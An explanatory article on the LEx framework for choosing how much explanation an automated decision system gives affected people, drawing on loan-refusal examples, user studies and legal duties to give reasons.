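# The Layers of Explanation (LEx) framework for explaining automated decisions

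## What LEx is and the problem it addresses

The Layers of Explanation (LEx) framework is a procedure for deciding how much explanation an AI system should give a person it has made a decision about. Ronal Singh, Upol Ehsan, Marc Cheong, Mark Riedl and Tim Miller proposed it in a short paper, *LEx* (April 2021). It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of computer science concerned with giving people understandable reasons for what AI models do.

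Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a model trained on past loans, and the model turns down a man who earns $30,000 a year. The bank could tell him only that it has refused the loan. It could also name his income as the reason, add that an income above $42,000 would have been enough, or go further and advise him to look for a better-paid job. The last message looks the most useful to someone who wants to apply again, but it may upset him. Before choosing a message, a designer who uses LEx therefore considers how much is at stake for the applicant (the "stakes") and how strongly he is likely to react to what the explanation mentions (the "sensitivity").

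Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a statement of reasons when they reject an applicant, and that the European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. So a lender usually has to explain something, but it still has to work out how to present the reasons to the applicant and whether to add advice.

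### The types of explanation, and recourse

A lending model takes in pieces of information about a case, called features, such as the applicant's income, debts and credit rating, and returns a decision. A feature-based explanation identifies the features that mattered to that decision, as in "We refused your loan because of your income." Binns and colleagues describe two existing tools that produce such explanations, LIME and QII. Both list the features that contributed to an output, along with the strength and direction of each contribution.

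A contrastive explanation also states how the features would have to differ for another outcome: "If your income had been above $42,000, we would have approved your loan." Many papers call this a counterfactual explanation. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, set out the usual way of finding one, which Sandra Wachter and her co-authors proposed in 2017. Write x for the applicant's features, f for the model and y′ for the outcome he wants. A program then searches for an alternative set of features, c, that makes this sum as small as possible:

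loss(f(c), y′) + distance(x, c)

The first term shrinks as the model's output for c gets closer to approval. The second term keeps c near the real applicant. Without it, the program might report that a millionaire with no debts would have got the loan, which is true but unhelpful.

A directive explanation also suggests actions that could bring about the desired outcome: "You could get your income above $42,000 by finding a better-paid job." Singh and colleagues describe a contrastive explanation as giving a starting point and a goal but not the actions that connect them. Their formal definition of a directive explanation adds those actions as a policy, π, which is a plan that leads from x to c or at least makes c more likely. They treat the search for π as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. The model can account for the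 chance that a promotion may never come through, and for debts being harder for some borrowers to pay off than for others. The advice can be specific ("pay off your car loan") or general ("reduce your total debt"), and general advice leaves the applicant more room to decide what to do. The method was only a proof of concept at that stage, and the team wrote the explanations in their experiment by hand.

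Much of this work aims at recourse, a person's ability to change an unfavourable automated decision by changing something about their situation. An applicant has recourse if she can pay off her car loan, apply again and be approved. An accurate explanation may not offer recourse. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had not defaulted in the previous five years, which she cannot undo. Income is less clear-cut, because only some people can raise theirs.

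One remedy, which Ustun and colleagues published in 2019, is to search only among features that people can change and pick the easiest change that reverses the decision. But a feature that people can generally change may be fixed for a particular applicant. Lenders can offer several contrastive explanations in the hope that one fits. Even then, the applicant learns only which numbers in his file would have to change, and must work out for himself how to change them. Directive explanations are meant to fill this gap.

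### Why a fuller explanation can fail

The *LEx* paper starts from the premise that social factors affect how people respond when a system justifies a decision about them personally. If recourse were all that mattered, the best policy would be to give a directive explanation whenever one exists. But a tool that ignores people's responses can fail even when everything in its output is correct.

For the refused applicant, the income threshold and the advice to find a better-paid job both concern the same $12,000 gap. But the threshold is a fact about the bank's model, while the advice assumes that better work is available to him and that he hasn't thought of looking for it. In a loan study by Singh and colleagues, many participants found advice of this sort "condescending" or "impolite". A designer who ranked explanations only by how much useful information they contain would still have chosen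 this advice.

A rating of emotional reaction alone would make a poor guide, partly because an applicant who is annoyed but knows what to do next may be better off than one who is content but doesn't. It also seems odd to withhold useful advice to avoid upsetting someone. LEx considers the stakes of the decision as well as the emotional reaction.

### Human-centred explainable AI

LEx comes out of human-centred explainable AI, a line of research that designs explanations around the people who receive them and their circumstances, as well as the model. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) introduced the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They argued that explainable AI always involves an unstated question, "explainable to whom?", and that the answer determines what a good explanation is. For example, an engineer working on a self-driving car needs to know different things from a passenger riding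 in it.

Their own case study used the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations of moves from 60 people and trained a neural network on them to produce plain-English reasons for an AI player's moves. One version of the network had access only to the part of the screen that the AI player took into account, while another had access to the whole screen and gave fuller reasons. People who watched the videos noticed the difference without knowing anything about the networks, and they generally preferred the fuller reasons. This is good evidence that wording and detail change how people receive an explanation of the same behaviour. But the fuller reasons could mention things that had played no part in the AI player's choice. People's reactions don't show whether an explanation is true, and neither of LEx's two ratings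 measures accuracy, so a designer has to check it separately.

In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, an essay for The Gradient, Ehsan describes a technology company that had built a tool to help security analysts manage their firewall settings. The tool was accurate and explained its recommendations in technical terms, but hardly anyone used it. The company assumed that it needed better models. When Ehsan interviewed the analysts, he found that they were worried about being blamed if the tool was wrong. Use rose sharply once the tool also showed how colleagues had handled similar recommendations. Ehsan is describing his own consulting work and gives no figures, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof. It also concerns professionals who work with a system, whereas LEx deals with people affected by a system's decisions, who usually can't ignore a decision because it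 was badly explained.

By 2021, explainable AI had plenty of techniques but much less guidance on choosing among them. A survey chapter, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), describes a "vast collection of algorithms" and lists what human-centred research can add: letting users' needs drive the choice of technique, finding flaws in existing methods, and supplying conceptual frameworks. LEx is a small framework for doing the first of these.

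### The 2021 workshop and the paper's status

The five authors wrote the LEx paper for a May 2021 workshop at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. In their proposal, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, the organisers (Ehsan, Mara and colleagues) complained that researchers often build explanation techniques on their own intuitions about what is clear, which they described with a phrase borrowed from Miller, "inmates running the asylum". They asked for work on who receives an explanation, why they want one and where the system operates. They emphasised "operationalizing", meaning turning general principles into usable frameworks, design guidelines and evaluation methods. The full title of the LEx paper echoes that word, and its rating of stakes is an attempt to account for where a system operates.

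The paper's acceptance by the workshop meant that the idea was worth discussing, not that anyone had shown the framework to work. The call for papers, EasyChair's *HCXAI2021* (2021), asked for submissions of up to four pages that took "a well-justified position" and could start a lively discussion, and it welcomed work in progress. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, a later proposal by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, reports that the workshop received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24, and that over 100 people attended. The call assigned reviewing to the organising committee, which included both Ehsan and Riedl, though the organisers also recruited outside reviewers.

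LEx is a position paper of a few pages. It contains worked examples from several domains but no experiment of its own. Its evidence about how people react comes from earlier studies, mainly the loan study by Singh and colleagues and the experiments by Binns and colleagues.

Its authors came from two groups whose interests overlapped:

- Ronal Singh, of the University of Melbourne, was the first author of the loan study on directive explanations.
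- Tim Miller, a co-author of that study, had written a widely used review of what the social sciences know about explanation.
- Marc Cheong, also at Melbourne, works on digital ethics.
- Upol Ehsan, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had developed the *Frogger* explanations and co-organised the workshop.
- Mark Riedl, a professor at the same institute, worked with Ehsan on both and studies storytelling and common-sense reasoning in AI.

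Five people wrote the LEx paper and state that they contributed equally, so "Singh's framework" is only shorthand for their joint work. The paper's title has "AI Explanations" where its listing on the preprint server arXiv has "Machine Learning Explanations", but both refer to the same document.

### The analogy with contextual integrity

The five authors use a comparison with a theory of privacy to clarify how an explanation can be appropriate in one place and not in another. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on the norms of particular contexts, so people should gather and pass on information in ways that suit the setting it comes from. A post on Michael Zimmer's website, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), gives an example. It is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about his physical condition but not his salary, and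 the reverse is true at a bank.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, asks whether a given flow of information is appropriate, and rejects the idea that privacy means keeping information in. LEx treats explanations similarly. Neither view fixes how much information is right, and under LEx saying more is sometimes better and sometimes worse.

LEx otherwise differs from Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it is passed on. When a bank explains a refusal to an applicant, the information is about the applicant, who supplied much of it. The explanation can still go wrong without any information leaking, because the harm LEx addresses is distress or insult, which a theory of privacy was not designed to measure.

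The word "sensitive" causes a further difficulty. Nissenbaum objects to accounts that make privacy depend on a single factor, such as whether information is "sensitive". Sensitivity is one of only two ratings in LEx, although there it refers to emotional reaction, not secrecy. LEx can be read as a kind of shortcut that Nissenbaum accepts. She allows a designer working in a carefully defined setting to sort information into two classes, as when a hospital restricts records of mental disorders more tightly than most others, provided that the designer stays alert to what the shortcut leaves out.

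LEx mainly leaves out the purpose of a context, for which it has no separate rating. Nissenbaum judges a norm about information by the aims of its context as well as the interests of the people involved, and those aims can override what an individual would prefer. For example, a doctor may have to report an infectious disease that the patient would rather keep private. A similar test for loans would consider the purpose of lending, and might favour blunt advice that helps people borrow safely even when it upsets them. The analogy supports the claim that the right explanation varies with the setting, but the decision to rate stakes and sensitivity in particular needs a separate defence.

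## How to apply LEx to a decision

*LEx* organises the procedure around three questions: who receives explanations, why each of those people needs one, and how the designer should explain the decision to them. The designer answers "who" and "why" first, then answers "how" by choosing between the baseline, which states only the decision, and three layers: a feature-based explanation (Layer 1), a contrastive explanation (Layer 2) and a directive explanation (Layer 3). The ratings of stakes and sensitivity are meant to guide that choice.

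### Who needs an explanation, and what for

An explainee is a person who receives an explanation, and most systems have several kinds. For credit decisions, Singh and colleagues list customers, loan officers, managers, regulators and the people who build the models. The designer writes down each group and its goal. A refused applicant may want to know how to get a loan next time, while a loan officer has to tell the applicant the decision and answer questions about it. A regulator wants to check that the bank acted lawfully, and won't be offended by an explanation that mentions the applicant's income.

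Goals also differ within a group. An applicant who suspects that the bank has recorded his income wrongly needs to see the figure it used, not advice about promotions. In the paper's loan example, the applicant wants approval in future. A bare refusal or the single word "income" would not give him a target, so his goal favours Layer 2 or Layer 3 even before anyone has rated anything.

### Rating the stakes and the sensitivity

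In LEx, the stakes of a decision are its consequences for a person, good or bad, and its effect on the person's agency. Stakes have three levels. For example, opening a social media account has low stakes, while applying for a business loan that could secure or ruin someone's finances has high stakes.

Sensitivity is how strongly a person responds emotionally to an explanation or to a feature it mentions, and it is either low or high. An explanation that someone can't buy a ticket because an event has sold out has low sensitivity. An explanation that refers to someone's ethnic background has high sensitivity, particularly for a member of a minority group.

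The two ratings give six combinations, and the paper has an example of each:

| Stakes | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An anti-spam check blocks a new social media account, and the site asks the user to try again | A website recommends products on the basis of a user's purchases or demographic group |
| Medium | A program grades a student's exam writing from historical patterns | An automated recruitment system decides a job application because of a protected feature |
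| High | A lender refuses a small trader's loan because of a business rule | A court denies an accused person bail, for instance because of a statistical link to a protected feature |

The ratings can differ because stakes depend on the decision and sensitivity depends on the message. A poor product recommendation does a shopper almost no harm, but being told "we chose this because of your age" can still upset them.

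The definition of sensitivity covers both explanations and features. In the loan example, the ratings must apply to whole messages, because the example keeps the income threshold but drops the advice to earn more, even though both concern income. A designer should therefore draft the possible messages first and then rate each one.

### Sensitive features, protected features and combinations

A protected feature is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, that the law often bars from use in a decision. A lender can legitimately consider income, but an explanation that mentions it can still hurt. Singh and colleagues suggest calling features that need this kind of care "semi-protected". They compare these features to body weight, which a doctor may have to discuss with a patient but should discuss without using the word "obese". A legal department's list of protected features therefore can't replace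 a sensitivity rating.

The recruitment and bail examples in the grid blur this distinction, because both decisions depend on a protected feature. If a system rejected a job applicant because of her ethnicity, the main problem is the decision, and explaining it at a different layer won't fix it. A designer who finds a protected feature among the reasons should check whether the system may lawfully use it before working on the wording of the explanation.

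Features can also be more sensitive together than apart. LEx refers here to intersectionality, an idea that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. She argued that discrimination law treated race and sex separately and so missed harms that fell on Black women in particular. In LEx, overlapping features may shape a person's circumstances and make an explanation more sensitive. For example, an applicant from a minority group might accept a message that mentions her income, or one that mentions her neighbourhood, but read a message that mentions both as a comment on her ethnicity.

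Rating is harder than it looks from the grid because a model with ten features has more than a thousand possible combinations of them, far too many to rate by hand. It is more practical to check the combinations that appear in a message.

### The veil of ignorance

A feature can be highly sensitive for one group and hardly sensitive for another. Ethnicity, for instance, may be less sensitive for someone from the dominant culture. A designer from that culture could easily rate its sensitivity too low, so LEx calls for designers to set aside what they know of their own social and personal circumstances.

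*LEx* recommends, in a side note, a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. In the loan example, the designer imagines that she might be either the bank's manager or the man on $30,000 a year, and asks which message she could accept in either position.

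The veil of ignorance can reduce a designer's bias, but it can't give her knowledge she lacks. A well-paid designer who sets aside her own salary still doesn't know how "ask for a promotion" sounds to someone whose employer has just refused him one, so she would have to ask people in that position. LEx also doesn't include a method for weighing explainees against each other when a message would help nine applicants and humiliate the tenth. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off, which might favour the tenth applicant, but LEx doesn't include this priority.

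### Choosing a layer for the refused loan

The LEx loan example leaves the amounts blank, but it fits a refused applicant whom Singh and colleagues call Evan. He earns $30,000 a year and wants to borrow $12,500 over 60 months. His goal is to get approval in future, and the stakes are high. With the baseline, he learns only that the bank has refused the loan. Layer 1 names his income and the weight the model gives it. Layer 2 gives the $42,000 threshold, and Layer 3 adds the suggestion that he get a second job or ask for a promotion.

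The LEx paper concludes that the bank may decide to stop at Layer 2, because some ways of talking about income can offend. Layer 2 gives Evan a target salary 40% above his current one, without commenting on his career.

The LEx paper adds that explaining is an interactive process, so Layer 2 is a default, and the bank could go on to Layer 3 if Evan asks for more detail. That seems right, since people are less likely to feel patronised by advice they have asked for. The bank should probably tell Evan that suggestions are available, because otherwise he may not think to ask.

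A conversation can also show which actions are practical for the recipient. Singh and colleagues point out that whoever gives an explanation may not know how burdensome or feasible an action is for that person. If the bank asks Evan, it may learn that he already has a second job, but he has to disclose more about himself to get better advice.

### Choosing a layer for the locked account

In the paper's low-stakes example, an IT administrator helps an employee whose account has been disabled. The Layer 1 message gives login attempts as the reason. The Layer 2 message adds that there were more than 10, so the employee can infer that fewer attempts would have left the account open. Layer 3 adds two remedies, resetting the counter of login attempts or waiting 48 hours for an automatic reset.

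The LEx paper places both the domain and the feature in the lower part of the grid and concludes that the system could offer Layer 3 straight away. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the ratings may not be the only reason it holds. Waiting 48 hours is certain to work and takes no effort, whereas Evan can't control whether he is promoted. LEx doesn't rate how feasible the advice is, and feasibility could explain the difference between the two examples just as well as sensitivity does.

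The example also shows why "who" needs an exact answer. In most workplaces only an administrator can reset the counter, so half of the Layer 3 message is useful to the administrator and the other half to the employee.

### Does an inappropriate layer rule out the higher ones?

LEx's one firm rule about the layers is that if one is inappropriate, any higher layer is too, because higher layers refer back to lower ones. If Evan finds the $42,000 threshold insulting, he will also be insulted by a message that repeats it and adds career advice. A designer could therefore save some work by starting at Layer 1, moving up one layer at a time and stopping at the first message that fails. However, a Layer 3 message can still be inappropriate when the Layer 2 message is acceptable.

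The rule follows if each layer contains everything in the layer below and added content never undoes an offence.

The definitions mostly support the claim about content, but the loan example doesn't quite fit it. The example's Layer 1 message gives the model's weights, while the Layer 2 and Layer 3 messages leave them out. If an applicant objected to seeing a number attached to his income, moving up a layer would resolve the objection.

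The claim about offence is more doubtful. A bare income threshold may sound like a permanent rejection to someone who has no prospect of earning more, though a helpful next sentence could soften it. Advice can also focus on something less sensitive than income. In another case from Singh and colleagues, Paul earns $35,000 and asks for $20,000 over 60 months to start a small business. The model rejects his application because of the size and length of the loan, and the directive explanation suggests that he reapply for $8,000 over 36 months, without needing to discuss his salary. If the model would also approve a smaller loan for Evan, a Layer 3 message about loan size could be kinder than a Layer 2 message about income.

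A defender of the rule could reply that income and loan size need separate sets of layers. Advice about income is still no better than the income threshold, but advice about loan size builds on a different, inoffensive threshold. This reply works, but it narrows the rule. A designer who finds a Layer 2 message about income offensive can no longer dismiss Layer 3 altogether and has to check whether changing another feature could lead to approval.

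The rule also can't start from the baseline of giving no explanation. Refusing someone a loan that his business depends on, without explaining why, may well be inappropriate. If the rule applied there, it would absurdly forbid every explanation because giving none was inappropriate.

A message can be inappropriate because it contains something hurtful or because it omits something the person needs. A higher layer can supply what was missing but usually keeps the hurtful content, so the rule is plausible only for hurtful content. Even in the locked-account example, "login attempts" alone gives the employee too little information, and going up a layer fixes this.

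### Gaps in the procedure

The most obvious gap in LEx is the lack of a table or formula for choosing a layer from the six combinations. The paper uses Layer 3 for a case with low stakes and low sensitivity, and suggests Layer 2 for a high-stakes case with a sensitive feature. It gives no medium-stakes example. A designer who wants to explain an automated exam grade can find the case in the grid, but still has to decide how much to tell the student.

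It is also unclear what the stakes rating contributes. In the loan example, the paper describes credit as a high-stakes domain, then stops at Layer 2 because advice about income can offend. The argument would be the same without the remark about stakes. The locked-account example doesn't clarify this, because both of its ratings are low and either could have justified the choice.

High stakes could favor a higher or a lower layer, since a person with a lot to lose has more use for advice but may also be more easily hurt by it. One possible fix is to use the explainee's goal to set the lowest useful layer, sensitivity to set the highest acceptable one, and stakes to choose which takes priority when they conflict. If someone badly needed a loan, the bank would then risk annoying him to make sure he knew what to do. This would give stakes a clear role, but it goes beyond the paper.

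The grid and the loan example also seem inconsistent. The grid puts a refused loan under lower sensitivity, while the example treats the applicant's income as sensitive. They may be compatible, because the small trader in the grid fails to meet a business rule, which could be much less personal than a salary. But then lending has no single place in the grid, and the designer has to rate every reason separately. A designer who relied only on the grid's loan entry could easily give Evan the career advice that the authors want to withhold.

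The authors describe LEx as a "lens" for assessing whether an explanation is appropriate, which answers some of these complaints. A lens leaves the decision to the designer's judgement, and a precise table would have implied more evidence than they had. The description helps less with the complaint about stakes, because designers using a lens still need to know what each of its two ratings adds. The authors write that LEx "enables practitioners to judge an explanation's appropriateness", and two practitioners could apply it to the same case and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

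The paper ends with three open questions:

- What makes a feature sensitive for an individual, and how can software that generates explanations take account of it?
- How do those factors change from one domain to another?
- What design guidelines would let users decide what explanation they receive, when and how?

The question about individuals is the most pressing, because the procedure relies on predicting people's reactions but includes no method for doing so. Giving users more control would reduce the need for prediction. If Evan can choose whether to see the career advice, the bank doesn't have to guess how he will react to it.

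### Legal duties to give reasons

The law limits the use of the baseline for some decisions. In the United States, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, requires a lender that refuses a consumer credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can request them within 60 days. A low credit score or an internal policy isn't a sufficient reason. Layer 1 is enough, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. However, the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it is sensitive. The April and May 2026 amendments summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern other matters. Colorado will go further from January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks there will have to show customers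 all the data that an AI used to deny them a loan. European Union law can also require more than Layer 1. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one. They added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to Layer 2. A company that wants to withhold details as trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

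## How people react to the different layers

LEx stops at Layer 2 for Evan on the assumption that he can accept the $42,000 threshold but may take offence at career advice. The evidence for this comes mainly from one of the 15 scenarios in the 2021 loan study.

### The 2021 loan study

Singh and colleagues recruited 70 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 54 whose written answers showed that they had engaged with the task. Each worker played a loan officer. They reviewed 15 applicants, of whom a model had refused nine and approved six, and ranked three messages by how suitable they were to send.

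One message was a contrastive explanation ("non-directive"). The other two were directive explanations, one with specific advice ("directive-specific") and one with general advice ("directive-generic"). The team padded the contrastive messages so that workers wouldn't choose by length. Every message followed an introduction that named the feature behind the decision, so the study compares Layer 2 with two versions of Layer 3 and doesn't test Layer 1 or the baseline.

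The workers produced 810 rankings. They put specific advice first in 396 (49%), general advice first in 214 (26%) and the contrastive explanation first in 200 (25%). They put the contrastive explanation last in 422, just over half. This study is the main evidence for sometimes holding back advice, even though the workers usually wanted to give it.

Workers also differed a lot from one another. Four never put the contrastive explanation first, while one did so in 12 of the 15 scenarios. Singh and colleagues predicted choices best when they accounted for both the worker and the scenario. A designer who rates each message once for all applicants can account for the scenario but not for differences between applicants.

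### The income scenario

Evan's was the only refusal in which many workers objected to the tone of the advice. They ranked the three messages to him as follows:

| Message | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: his income needs to be above $42,000 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Specific advice: get a promotion, a second job or a new job | 20 | 8 | 26 |
| General advice: find approaches to increase his income | 15 | 29 | 10 |

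Most workers (35 of 54) still ranked some form of advice first, but 35% chose the contrastive explanation, compared with 18% across the other eight refusals (79 of 432 choices). Twenty-six workers ranked specific advice last, its worst result in any scenario.

The figure of 35 understates the case for LEx because it combines two rather different messages. The totals in the table imply that between 26 and 34 workers ranked the bare threshold above the specific advice. If the bank had only those two messages to choose from, about half of the workers, and possibly a clear majority, would have agreed with LEx.

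General advice did better. At least 25 workers must have preferred it to the bare threshold, and only 10 put it last. LEx has a single directive layer, so a designer who follows it would reject both kinds of advice together. That may be a small loss here, since telling Evan to "find approaches to increase your income" adds almost nothing to the threshold.

The workers' comments suggest why the specific advice did badly. One wrote that both kinds of advice "feel condescending" and that Evan might not be able to earn more. Another said that getting a better job is "easier said than done", and a third thought it was unreasonable to expect during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comments complain both that the advice is rude and that it is unrealistic, but LEx has a rating only for the first complaint.

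Paul can immediately follow the advice to apply for a smaller, shorter loan. Thirty-three workers put that specific advice first, while only eight chose the contrastive explanation. His case differs from Evan's both in the feature involved and in how easy the advice is to follow. Because only one scenario involves income, it's impossible to tell whether workers were protecting Evan from a sensitive subject or from a suggestion he probably couldn't use.

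### Favourable decisions

LEx doesn't take into account whether the person got the decision they wanted, though this may affect how much explanation they want. The two scenarios in which the contrastive explanation was most often the first choice (25 and 29 times out of 54) both involved approved loans. One worker said that a customer with an approved loan "doesn't care what might have happened".

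However, the advice in some of these scenarios was strange. The model approved a loan for an applicant called Amir because his credit card had a low spending limit. The directive messages told him that he would not have got the loan with a limit above $5,000, and then explained how to raise his limit above that amount. It's hard to see why a loan officer would want to send this. Another successful applicant, Ashley, received a more sensible warning that missing her card payments for six months would lower her credit rating to a level at which the bank would have refused her. In her case, 32 workers put the specific version first and only 12 chose the contrastive one. The approved loans are therefore weak evidence that good news makes people want less detail.

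*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) provides more direct evidence from a choice-based conjoint study, a survey that infers preferences from people's choices between options with different characteristics. Contrastive explanations were unpopular unless they followed a negative outcome, such as a refused loan. This makes sense, since people have little use for information about changing a result they already like. A designer could reasonably ask whether the decision was favourable before rating anything else.

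### What the loan study leaves open

The workers were imagining a conversation with a customer, so people receiving bad news about their own loan might have different preferences. A loan officer may avoid career advice because it is embarrassing to give, while an applicant who needs the money may want to hear it. Applicants may instead like the advice less than the workers did, because advice about your own salary is harder to dismiss than advice about someone else's. The study measured only which message people preferred, and Singh and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether directive explanations help people decide what to do.

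The team published an expanded version in a journal in 2023, with one quantitative and one qualitative online study, each covering credit scoring and employee satisfaction. People again preferred both kinds of directive explanation to contrastive ones, so the general preference for advice extends beyond loans. Their preferences again depended on individual and social factors. The team concluded that choosing a type of explanation requires information about the recipient, which a bank using LEx would have to collect itself.

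### Fairness and the style of explanation

The experiments that Binns and colleagues published in 2018 are the other main evidence behind LEx. They tested whether explanations affect how fair a decision seems. In their invented cases, a computer system turned someone down for a loan or a promotion, refused them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. The researchers showed these cases with no explanation or with one of four styles:

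- "Input influence" is the kind of list that LIME and QII produce, and is close to Layer 1.
- "Sensitivity" is a contrastive explanation (Layer 2), and the name has nothing to do with sensitivity in LEx.
- "Case-based" describes a similar past customer and what happened to them.
- "Demographic" gives statistics about groups, such as the share of female drivers who got the cheapest insurance.

LEx has no place for the case-based and demographic styles, and none of the four styles gives advice.

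Binns and colleagues first asked 19 people in a laboratory to think aloud about the cases. They then divided 325 online participants into five groups, and each group saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style hardly affected people's ratings of fairness, except for their ratings of whether the process was fair in the loan cases and whether the system had considered appropriate factors.

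In a final experiment, 65 people read about a person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time the style made a clear difference, and people rated case-based explanations lower than contrastive ones on whether the process was fair and the factors appropriate. The researchers suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of the case.

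If style matters mainly when people can compare explanations, as these results suggest, choosing the right layer may make less difference to a typical applicant than LEx assumes. Most refused applicants get one explanation from one lender, although people who shop around for credit may see several. People's preferences may also be weaker than the loan study found, because its workers always saw the three messages side by side.

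But Binns and colleagues didn't measure offence. They dropped questions about interactional justice (whether a decision-maker treats someone with dignity and respect), partly because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. Those questions were the closest to sensitivity as LEx defines it. Comments from the laboratory study suggest that the subject deserved more attention. One participant found the precise cut-offs in some explanations "mean", while another approved of telling a refused applicant that an extra £2,000 of income, or a smaller loan, would have been enough. People can therefore disagree about Layer 2 as well, which supports the emphasis on individual reactions in LEx but makes stopping at Layer 2 look less safe.

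### Rating explanations from the applicant's side

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to find out whether people think they could act on an explanation. They reduced 22 questions, drawn from fields such as patient education and computer security, to seven. These ask whether the information:

1. is clear and easy to understand
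2. helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
3. is relevant to their circumstances
4. is socially appropriate
5. lets them identify and correct misunderstandings about their situation
6. lets them identify at least one feasible action
7. lets them break an action down into explicit steps

The question about social appropriateness came partly from the "condescending" finding in the loan study.

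The team tested the questionnaire on 165 online workers in the United States, using loan decisions and predictions about whether employees would resign. They compared contrastive and directive explanations with prototypes, which are typical examples from the model's data. About half of the workers saw explanations in pairs and picked the more actionable one in each pair. They preferred directive explanations to contrastive ones, and contrastive ones to prototypes.

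The other workers rated one explanation at a time. In the loan cases they imagined being the applicant, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 2021 study. They rated directive explanations higher than contrastive ones for explaining the reasons and for breaking actions down into steps. Their ratings did not differ significantly on the other five questions, including those about social appropriateness and whether the person could identify a feasible action. One participant explained that an average person would already know how to improve a credit score.

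This partly supports LEx and partly challenges it. If applicants can work out what to do from a threshold, they lose less than it seems when an explanation stops at Layer 2. But these imagined applicants also didn't find advice noticeably less appropriate than a threshold, which weakens the reason for stopping there. Only about 40 people rated the loan explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The team also designed it to test the questionnaire, not to compare sensitive features with neutral ones. Like the loan study, it measured people's opinions about explanations, not what they did with them.

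### When more explanation leads to worse judgement

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports a much larger experiment that did measure performance. In it, 8,860 adults judged five credit card decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. Participants imagined being the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

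The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four types of explanation. The "data-centric" type, which has no equivalent in LEx, listed all the information available to the algorithm, including information it hadn't used. The "features-based" type, which matches Layer 1, showed only the features the algorithm had considered and their importance. A combined version added averages for past applicants and the source of each piece of information. The fourth type also included the decision rule.

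The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the exact wording of the messages. In one correct refusal, the features-based message named the applicant's four recent debt collection accounts as the most important factor. The added rule was that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts, so an applicant can infer that even one is too many. This was the closest the experiment came to Layer 2. No message gave advice, and there was no group without an explanation.

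The table gives percentages for the data-centric group, and differences from it in percentage points for the others.

| Result | Data-centric | Features-based (Layer 1) | Combined | Combined with rule (nearest to Layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
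| Spotted failure to consider a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the rule were the most likely to say they had enough information, but made the worst judgements. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, rather than whether the rule itself was sensible. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit limit, because it considered only debt collection accounts. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced the share of people who challenged this refusal from 71% to 59%.

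The experiment used invented applicants and a simplified algorithm. It also tested whether people could spot a mistake, which is a different task from working out how to get a loan next time. If the refusal is correct, a threshold may be what the applicant needs. LEx can partly allow for this, because the designer starts by asking why the person needs an explanation. But an applicant who was refused by mistake often doesn't know it, and may ask how to qualify instead of why the bank ignored his salary.

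The results also show that choosing a layer by asking people which explanation they like is risky. In the FCA experiment, people's satisfaction and their performance moved in opposite directions. The loan study did not measure performance, so the 49% who put specific advice first could be right about its value or simply find it reassuring.

### Avoiding offence without losing useful advice

Holding back advice can spare an applicant's feelings but leave him without a way to reach his goal. How much he loses depends on what he already knows. Evan surely knows that a promotion would raise his income, so he loses little if that suggestion is left out. Another applicant in the loan study, Judith, needed to improve her credit rating from F to C. The specific advice was that automatic card payments could achieve this in six months, which she might not have known. For her, 30 of the 54 workers ranked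 the specific advice first and 41 ranked the contrastive explanation last. A designer tempted to cut advice because it might offend should first check whether the person already knows it.

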